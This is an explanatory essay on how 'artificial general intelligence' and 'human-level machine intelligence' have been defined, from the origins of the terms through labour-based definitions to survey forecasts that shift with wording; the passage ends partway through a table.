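# "Artificial General Intelligence" or "Human-Level Machine Intelligence": Defining Advanced AI by General Ability or by Human Jobs

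## The two terms and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are two names for artificial intelligence far more capable than the specialised programs that dominated the field for most of its history. AGI usually means a machine that can handle a wide variety of problems, including ones its makers never planned for. HLMI usually means a machine that matches human ability, most often on the tasks employers pay humans to do. Writers on AGI disagree about how wide the variety of problems must be and how well the machine must perform across it, and many treat the two names as synonyms. Several surveys of AI researchers also use HLMI to mean "high-level machine intelligence".

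### Narrow, human-like, human-level, general

A narrow AI is a system that engineers build for one task or one class of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who helped name AGI, told Camille Morhardt on an Intel podcast that the intelligence in Deep Blue belonged to its engineers. They worked out how to combine algorithms to play chess well, and the program they built could not even play checkers.

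A "narrow" system can be highly capable. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than any person alive. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a system's intelligence and its generality are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the technology behind today's chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

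Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that people in this debate use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably. Human-like intelligence means thinking by processes comparable to ours, while human-level intelligence means thinking as well as humans do, by any process. Neither implies the other, since a machine could match people by very different means, or copy the organisation of human thought and perform badly.

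A chess engine plays chess far above human level, but it is not general at all. It is also not human-like, since it examines vastly more positions than any player could. Allen Newell and his colleagues anticipated this possibility in 1958, in remarks that *What is AGI?* quotes, a piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. But they cautioned that somebody might find a trick, "a device quite different from humans in its methods", that played excellent chess and from which nobody learned anything about human thinking.

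The chatbot is harder to place. It converses as a person would, which makes it human-like in the everyday sense, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu reserve the word for the underlying process, and next-word prediction on a vast body of text does not obviously match how people come to think. Its level of performance depends on the task and the version. Even people who care mostly about generality disagree about whether it is general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, looks at what a system can do when asked. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines got language, because users could then ask a model for an open-ended set of things, many of which nobody had directly trained it to do. Voss, who looks at what a system could go on to learn, disagrees. He told Morhardt that a language model is "read-only" because the model itself does not change once training ends, although new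 information can sit in a database beside it or in its short-term memory.

People are human-like and human-level more or less by definition, but they are not general in the sense of being good at everything. MIRI observes that particular humans are terrible or mediocre at most tasks and much better than average at only a few. A team could combine the best narrow programs into what MIRI calls a "Kludge AI", and its scores would be uneven in much the same way. But it might well lack the ability to take on fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary settings, and to apply what it learned in one domain to another. Voss makes a similar point using the example of children, who know very little but can learn a great deal.

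A claim that a machine is "human-level" is incomplete until someone says at which tasks and compared with which humans. Calling it "general" also leaves open which problems that covers and how much opportunity the machine has to learn them first.

### An old aim and a 1997 paper about weapons

The founders of AI wanted machines that could think, learn and reason as people do, and according to Voss they expected success within a year or two. When this proved much harder than they had hoped, researchers turned to problems they could solve one at a time. The same history appears on the AGI conference series' website, *Artificial General Intelligence*, where the "original goal" of thinking machines gives way to decades of narrow AI.

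Some researchers once hoped that solving one hard problem would amount to solving machine intelligence as a whole. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Programs later reached that strength, but ultra-intelligence did not follow. John McCarthy, Ray Solomonoff, John Laird and Nils Nilsson continued to write about the broader aim under the name "human-level AI". In 2005 Nilsson proposed measuring it by the share of human jobs that machines could perform.

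The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, or a military production system that ran without people, would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each side would have to start its build-up before the other or lose.

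AI entered the argument because people were the bottleneck. In Gubrud's view it was people, more than materials or technology, who set the scale of industrial production and military operations. They get tired, they make mistakes, and they resist senseless wars. Computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work, but what was missing was "a general replacement for the human brain". His definition of *advanced* artificial general intelligence, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, has three conditions:

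- The system must rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed".
- It must be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge".
- It must be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

The first condition compares the systems with humans, though more with the brain as equipment than with what people achieve. The second is about generality. The third is about work and is clearly the most important to Gubrud. He writes that what matters is that such systems can replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. They need not be conscious, and engineers need not model them on the brain. He considers it likely that real systems will be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and will bypass human equivalence as they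 become more capable.

The first known definition of AGI, in Gubrud's paper, already includes a labour criterion, so the term did not begin as an idea purely about breadth that economists or companies later tied to jobs. But the paper did not shape later use of the term, because the people who made it famous had not read the paper. It shows how naturally one author combined general ability with the capacity to do human jobs, but tells us little about how other people came to combine them.

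### Naming a book

The term that caught on, "artificial general intelligence", came from a search for a book title. In about 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", as Goertzel puts it in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel dropped it partly because he thought it too provocative and partly because, as he told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too, in its own sense. He worked on narrow AI himself, applying machine learning to genomic data.

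So Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems, such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis, associated with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel wanted a name for an engineering goal, and that debate was a distraction. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he recalls that the group also considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Pei Wang, another contributor to the book, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order.

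In his written account, Goertzel says that "artificial general intelligence" was proposed by Shane Legg, who had worked for him in the late 1990s and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind. Voss told Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg tried out various ideas and settled on the title together. In the podcast clip, Goertzel is less sure and says the proposal came from "either" Legg or Voss. He suspects that both of them think they invented it. The private emails would settle the question, but the answer matters little because the accounts agree on the date, the people and the reason for needing a name.

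They also agree about what "general" was supposed to convey. Voss told Seth Earley, another podcast host, that it meant broad as opposed to narrow, and that it also alluded to *g*, the general intelligence factor in psychology. Psychologists infer *g* from the way people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ tests are meant to measure it. This second meaning, which is easy to miss now, ties "general" to a quantity that psychologists discovered by comparing humans with one another. Anyone who picks "AGI" over "human-level" to get away from the human case still has to explain that connection.

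Goertzel was never very fond of the name. He grants that "artificial" is slightly inaccurate and "intelligence" poorly defined, and that no real system will ever be totally general. He kept the name because he thought it was better than the alternatives.

### One community, two labels

Goertzel dates the book, his and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2005, though IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007 as the year he popularised the term. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had been hiding AGI ambitions for fear of damaging their reputations.

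Mainstream AI researchers were meanwhile holding their own meetings under the older label. In October 2004 AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium called "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research" as part of its autumn series, chaired by Patrick Winston and Nicholas Cassimatis. Goertzel and Pennachin, the editors of the AGI book, presented their own system there in a paper with Looks, *Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004), whose subtitle offers an architecture for "general intelligence".

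Goertzel thinks the two circles differed somewhat in substance. He told Muehlhauser that he deliberately did not found the AGI effort on the earlier human-level discussions, because those tended to tie the goal to a favoured method and he wanted a community open to any approach. Yet many of the people carried over. Marcus Hutter's work drew on Solomonoff, Selmer Bringsjord's logic-based approach went back to McCarthy, and Paul Rosenbloom came from Soar, a long-running project to build a complete cognitive system. The split was over how to organise the field rather than over two worked-out definitions of its goal.

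In practice, people used the labels interchangeably almost at once, including Goertzel. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) said that he disliked "human level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low and made little sense for a mind very unlike ours. Shortly afterwards he predicted a renaissance of "AGI, or human level intelligence research". The AGI Conference website calls for a return to "human level intelligence" and "more broadly" to AGI, which suggests that AGI is broader but not by how much. MIRI introduces Nilsson's jobs test as a test for "human-level AI", explains that term as "what I've been calling AGI", and adopts the test as a working definition. Voss explains AGI as the ability to learn almost any skill, then describes his company as getting closer to human-level AI.

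METR's *AGI* (2025), a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, still switches between the two kinds of definition. It starts with the common one, a system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A few paragraphs later, it defines the term for its own use as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. A reader could miss that the subject has changed from what a system can do to which work it takes over, and that the standard has risen from human level to expert level.

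In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "illusion of consensus" for the general problem that a shared term makes people believe they share a goal. They think researchers should stop organising the field around AGI, which is a stronger conclusion than the history requires. A loose name helped a scattered group of researchers find one another, and a strict definition might have kept many of them away at that stage. The looseness becomes a problem when somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived.

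In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". Within days, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Musser reports that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly, and that the model lacks a creative spark.

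Money can also depend on the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate $100 billion in profits. Subasioglu and Subasioglu think this detaches the term from any claim about capability. Whether they say "AGI" or "human-level", an economist who wants to know when wages will fall, a survey-taker asking experts when advanced AI will arrive, and a researcher choosing what to build next may each need a different definition.

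## Labour-based definitions: intelligence as the ability to do human jobs

Many economists and survey researchers define advanced AI by the share of human jobs or tasks that machines can do, because they mostly want to know how it will affect paid work. Small differences in wording can mean that the same machine meets one of these labour-based definitions but not another.

### Nilsson's employment test

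In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. In the main passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson writes that AI programs pass only if they can do the "jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He measures progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

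The score is the fraction of jobs on a list that a machine could do acceptably. Nilsson used America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the slides for a Stanford lecture. The 22 jobs in his sample include computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. Taken literally, the fraction gives every job the same weight, so automating the work of geographers would count as much as automating the work of retail salespeople, although there are far more retail salespeople.

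The word "acceptably" leaves room for judgement. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reduces that room with a scoring rule. For each part of a task, the rater decides whether AI could finish it to a standard that would satisfy a supervisor, client or regulator. A human may briefly check the result, but a part that needs substantial human revision counts as a failure. The task's score is the share of its parts that AI could complete, weighted by the time each part takes.

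Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that his test was far too difficult. He responded by asking, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of the jobs in the test.

To reach this goal, Nilsson rejects special-purpose systems in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, in a passage that *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes at length. He would start with a system that has a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. Part of his reason may be in the lecture slides, which open with Alan Turing's remark that a universal computer makes it unnecessary to have "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", because programming one machine replaces the engineering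 of many. With an educable system, teaching would replace much of the programming. Such a system could also learn a job that did not exist when its makers drew up the list of jobs.

Nilsson wanted general ability and proposed to measure it by its results, but his score does not reward generality itself. A fleet of special-purpose machines, one for each job, would get full marks, so we cannot tell from the results alone whether general ability produced them.

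As MIRI points out, Nilsson also relaxed the test after first stating it. He chose to "finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated" and ask only whether we have the capability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The relaxed test excludes the effects of laws, customs and employers' reluctance, but the capability to automate a job is harder to observe than actual automation. MIRI suggests making a fixed list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. It calls this "a bit 'unfair'" because probably no single human could pass all the exams. But an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that never sleeps and hardly forgets could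 train much faster.

AGI researchers also adopted Nilsson's goal. Adams and eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, thought human general intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, so they settled for what they called a pragmatic, high-level goal and quoted Nilsson's.

### How the surveys word it

The best-known survey definition comes from a poll about the future of AI that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted among four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided "human-level intelligence" because the notion was elusive and put some respondents off, and avoided established terms such as AGI because these would have associated the questionnaire with one camp. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that matches or beats "a typical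 human" at "most human professions".

Both "most" and "typical human" were unclear. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, but eventually agreed to answer. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. These could differ, because some occupations employ far more people than others. The comparison with a typical human also fits skilled work poorly. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine could match one without being able to perform surgery either. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reused their definition almost unchanged.

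Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used a stricter definition of HLMI in their 2016 survey. They did so partly because they feared that people had understood the earlier definition to mean a relatively low level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In their version, which appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Unlike the earlier definition, this one requires machines to do every task, to outperform people rather than match them, and to cost less.

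Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept that sentence for their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, along with two instructions that accompanied it in 2016. Respondents should "Think feasibility, not adoption" and ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", which is defined by occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents put this milestone and the task-based one decades apart, even though machines able to do every task could presumably also do every job, or nearly every job.

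The 2019 survey used the name "human-level" again. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) told new respondents that human-level machine intelligence exists when machines can "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and do each of them better than the median person whose paid work it was in 2019. They defined the economically relevant tasks as those in O*NET, a widely used dataset of the tasks that current occupations require. They also told respondents to exclude tasks that law or culture restricts to humans.

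This is the most precise of the survey definitions. It specifies a list, a percentage and a comparison group, and its date keeps the standard fixed even if human workers later improve by using AI. But Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and gave them the old wording so that their answers could be compared. Their paper therefore uses HLMI for both "every task better and more cheaply" and "more than 90% of tasks", though they specify which one they mean when they compare the two.

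### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

The most influential labour-based definition is of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) rather than "human-level machine intelligence". OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new wording that month.

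The charter does not list the work it covers or specify how to measure "most", which could mean most tasks, hours, jobs or wages. Measuring by market value is also difficult because automation changes what work is worth. If machines made translation almost free, translation would shrink as a share of the economy's value, and the work that machines still could not do would make up more of what remained. A company could keep automating work and find that different work now counted as "most economically valuable work". Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting tasks on a fixed list.

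OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, explains the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026) without defining AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition of AGI because terms of their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In 2023 they agreed that AGI would require systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, so OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn the money first. The technology news site The Information revealed the threshold, $100 billion, in a December 2024 report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

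Profit is a poor measure of how much work a machine can do. A narrow system that placed advertisements extremely well might be very profitable, while one that replaced millions of workers might earn its maker very little if rivals with similar systems drove the price down. Still, having a numerical threshold was an advantage in a contract.

The threshold no longer applies. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would judge whether AGI had been achieved, and in April 2026 they removed the AGI clause altogether, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

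### Six choices behind the wording

Anyone who writes a labour-based definition has to choose between tasks and jobs, choose which humans to compare machines with, and decide how to treat cost, adoption, physical work and the number of systems. The table lists these choices for each definition, including those left open.

| Definition | Task or job | Which human | Cost | Feasibility or adoption | Physical work | One system or many |
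|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs, scored as a fraction | None named; "acceptably" | Not mentioned | Feasibility, after his revision | Included | Either; he preferred one |
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Most professions | A typical human | Not mentioned | Feasibility | Not singled out | One |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Feasibility | Not singled out | Either |
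| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Feasibility | Not singled out | Either |
| Zhang and colleagues, HLMI | Over 90% of tasks | The median person paid for the task in 2019 | Not mentioned | Feasibility | Included where O*NET lists it | Many, "collectively" |
| OpenAI's charter | Most "work" | Humans | Not mentioned | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

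Cost is important, although most rows of the table omit it. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) separates human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and only the second is of much use for predicting job losses. No law firm would replace a paralegal with a machine that cost a million dollars a day, even if the machine did the work perfectly and was a major scientific achievement.

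Many of these definitions require only that machines could feasibly do human work, because even a machine that is cheap enough may not replace anyone. In a chapter on the long-run effects of AGI, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) describes AGI as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Yet in his model, even in the long run, people may remain the only ones doing some "supplementary" work, meaning work that is not essential for unhindered growth.

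These definitions differ on whether physical work counts. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are manual, so software without a body could score no more than 14. METR counts only non-physical work, and raters following the 2025 scoring rule must assume that current AI cannot complete any subtask requiring bodily presence or dexterity. Read literally, the survey definitions include physical work, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought of it when asked about occupations and forgot it when asked about tasks. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that putting the mental above the physical is a judgement about which tasks have value. That seems right, although a forecaster may separate the two only because robots and software need not progress at the same speed.

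Labour-based definitions differ on whether one system must do everything, and this difference bears more on generality than any other. Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as "one that can carry out" most professions, which describes a single versatile system. Zhang and colleagues write "collectively", so a thousand narrow programs could together meet their definition even if none of them was general. The difference may not matter to an economist, but it should matter to anyone who treats HLMI and AGI as the same thing.

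### Ten jobs of ten tasks each

How much human work a machine can do can depend heavily on whether we count tasks or jobs. Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten tasks. A machine can do every task in two of the jobs and all but one task in each of the other eight. It can then do 92% of the tasks, but only 20% of the jobs from start to finish.

The machine meets the standard of Zhang and colleagues if it does its 92 tasks better than the median paid worker. It scores 20% on Nilsson's test, assuming that one missing task makes a job unacceptable. Müller and Bostrom would not count it as HLMI because it can do only two of the ten professions, not "most", and it fails both versions used by Grace and colleagues. OpenAI could argue either way, depending on whether work is counted by tasks or by whole jobs. Counted by tasks, the machine does most of the work, unless the eight tasks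 it fails carry more than half of the economic value.

The two percentages can also be much closer. If all eight failures were in one job, the machine would still do 92% of tasks, but it would do nine of the ten jobs in full. If the machine had an independent 92% chance of being able to do each task, it would on average do 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, of jobs in full. A survey-taker who knows only the share of tasks therefore cannot work out the share of jobs.

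Weighting tasks by time, as the 2025 scoring rule does, can also change the result. If the one task the machine fails takes up half the working day in each of the eight jobs, the machine's share of the work drops from 92% to 60%.

None of these figures gives the number of people who would lose their jobs. If all tasks take equally long, the eight leftover tasks add up to less than one full-time job. An employer might combine them and keep one person, or might need eight part-time specialists because nobody can do all eight. Employers also redesign work around machines. In OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Measurements of human-level ability may then be irrelevant to how far AI replaces people. For example, dishwasher is one of the jobs on Nilsson's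 list, but kitchens organise their work around dishwashing machines that don't wash dishes the way a person does at a sink.

### The case for defining AI by work

Labour-based definitions let people judge a machine without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. A hotel manager, for example, can tell whether the front desk is running properly. The definitions also apply regardless of how the machine works. Goertzel, who has his own objections to the term "human-level", explains in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that Nilsson cared whether a system could do the useful practical things that people do, not whether it could fool people into thinking it was human. Müller and Bostrom chose a behavioural definition for similar reasons.

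However, it is hard to check whether a machine can do a job by giving it exams instead of the work itself. METR examined code that AI models had written for real open-source projects. The code had passed automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers rejected half of it. Before correcting for this, METR estimated that the longest programming tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, could complete half the time were those that take a human 50 minutes. The corrected figure was about eight minutes. The field moves fast and the exact figures have aged, but the results still count against MIRI's plan for vocational exams, because a machine may pass an exam and still produce work that no employer would accept. They also support measuring real work, since the automatic tests alone had made the models look much more useful than they were.

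A stronger argument for these definitions is that economic consequences follow from them. Restrepo assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and derives that, as it grows more plentiful, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Deriving this from a definition about coping with novel problems would require an added assumption about jobs. Survey answers fit this link between HLMI and jobs. Walsh asked experts and members of the public when HLMI would arrive and which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Those who expected HLMI later typically judged fewer occupations to be at risk.

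### Two proposals from 2026

The journalist Garrison Lovely wants to drop the term AGI altogether. In Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from his book, he argues that AGI "focuses on the wrong thing (thinking like a human)" and that people have abused the term until it is useless. He replaces it with the "Obsoleting Machine", a machine that produces labour. It would join a team indefinitely, do the whole job, and make conventional employment unnecessary, except where people prefer a human or the law protects the job.

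The phrase "end to end" matters because, Lovely argues, automating 99.9% of a process can have vastly different effects from automating all of it, since someone still has to do the rest. His examples are self-driving cars and customer service agents, which still need some human intervention. The ten-jobs machine also needs some in eight of its jobs.

Lovely is right that employers buy finished work and that companies have greatly stretched the meaning of "AGI". But his complaint about thinking like a human does not fit the history of the term. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that such systems need not be modelled on the brain, and the people who later popularised the name wanted it to convey breadth. Lovely's own term also sets a very high threshold. A machine that left only one person in twenty with work would not make labour obsolete, but it would be the largest change to employment in living memory.

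In November 2026, Shane Legg, whom Goertzel credits with the name AGI, released an essay called *The Economics of Intelligence* with two economists, Alex Imas and Andrew Koh. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. He writes on his Substack that the essay defines thresholds of capability, such as "minimal AGI", by how they transform the economy.

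The three were trying to explain why AI agents had improved exponentially while the wider economy seemed almost unchanged. Part of their answer is that the economy changes when organisations that use AI compete with one another, so studying a single agent is the wrong approach. They therefore track both agents' competence at individual skills, such as coding, and their ability to work together, which they call coordination. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for AI that is exceptional at both. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising another activity inside the firm costs more than buying it on the market. With enough coordination, AI could let firms grow much larger before they reach that point, which Imas calls the "Coasian ceiling". Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

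This approach allows for changes in how work is organised, whereas a list of jobs takes the present organisation for granted. But nobody can locate the thresholds without an economic model, and a different model might put them elsewhere. The approach could also become circular. If people treated a transformed economy as the sign that AGI had arrived, "AGI will transform the economy" would be true by definition and would predict nothing. Nilsson's fraction avoids this problem because, at least in principle, one can measure it before anybody loses a job.

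### Unpaid and unnoticed work

All these definitions treat paid work as the work that matters, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a value choice. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They argue that when OpenAI measures AGI by economically valuable work, it assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. They find similar values in Nilsson's test and in Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test", which requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

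The line between paid and unpaid work can look arbitrary. Nilsson's list includes the work of a home health aide who washes and feeds an elderly man, but not the same work when his daughter does it unpaid on the aide's day off.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that Nilsson's test covers only conspicuous work. Every job has subtle parts that go unnoticed, as when a receptionist calms an anxious visitor. If O*NET leaves these out, a machine could do 90% of the listed tasks but much less than 90% of the work. The paper also warns against overlooking the human labour behind AI systems themselves. Grace and colleagues' word "unaided" partly answers this concern, because a machine that relies on hidden workers for part of a task has not done it unaided.

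Defenders of labour-based definitions can accept that they have made a value choice and still defend it. Someone who wants to know when wages will fall has a good reason to count paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to state value-laden assumptions openly but do not consider them a flaw in themselves, and the phrase "economically valuable" makes this one fairly explicit. Much unpaid work also has a paid counterpart. People hire cooks, cleaners, tutors, childminders and carers, so a machine that could do all paid jobs could also do most household work. The rest is mostly work that matters because of who does it, such as being somebody's parent, and Grace and colleagues already tell respondents to ignore aspects of that kind.

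This defence works for claims about the economy. It works less well for inferring "is as intelligent as a human" from "does most paid work", because pay depends on many things besides the intelligence a job requires. It also suits some definitions better than others. A home health aide counts as much as a financial examiner on Nilsson's list, but much less under OpenAI's wording if "economically valuable" means what the market pays.

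## How the wording of labour-based definitions changes expert forecasts

The wording of a labour-based definition can change experts' forecasts by decades, even when two wordings seem to describe the same event. Most of the evidence comes from surveys run between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, so their forecasts reflect what people believed at the time rather than current predictions.

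### Every task or every occupation

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Most of them forecast HLMI, the milestone that covers every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, the milestone that covers every occupation, and gave it a 50% chance within 122 years.

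Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, then averaged the curves.

Grace and colleagues asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023 and still found a gap between the dates forecast for the two milestones. The dates ought to be close, since the milestones are nearly the same.

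| Survey | Replies | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (recalculated) | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the task question and 774 answered the occupation question. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have held similar views. With groups this large, the 69-year difference between their forecasts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

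The curve-fitting did not create the gap either. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who gave the number of years until they saw a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was a 30% chance of every task within 20 years and a 2% chance of every occupation.

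Adamczewski also found that the occupation answers were polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents thought full automation almost certain by then, and another thought it almost impossible. The task answers never split so sharply. The 2116 date therefore averages two opposed groups, and few respondents may have expected a date near it.

### Easier definitions that made little difference

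A definition that is easier to meet should produce earlier forecasts, but the early date in Müller and Bostrom's survey may reflect its sample as much as its wording. Their version of HLMI covered only most professions, and their 170 replies had a median of 2040, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Over 40% of those replies came from people at AGI conferences, who expected HLMI soonest.

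Toby Walsh later gave almost the same easy definition to 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts, whose median forecasts were 2061 and 2065 respectively. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* treats the closeness of these dates to its own as a sign that its result holds outside machine learning. But its definition was much harder to meet than Walsh's, so the agreement could equally mean that both sets of respondents ignored the details and answered a vaguer question about when AI will be very advanced.

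In the 2019 survey, too, an easier definition had no visible effect on the forecast. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers, received 524 responses (20%), and had 289 usable forecasts for their milestone of more than 90% of tasks. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, the 50% date was 2058 for the harder milestone of *every* task, done both better and more cheaply.

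Among the 49 people from 2016 who answered the old wording again, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. So in 2019 the strict definition did get a later date than the easy one, as it should. But 49 people are too few to settle much, and the change in their forecast was not statistically significant.

### Many narrow systems or one broad one

Respondents paid more attention to wording when they could compare definitions. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 406 email addresses at three AI conferences and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. Some questions were about AI systems that could *collectively* do a given share of these tasks at or above the level of a typical human. Others were about one broadly capable system that could do them all. These are the median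 times to a 50% chance:

| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

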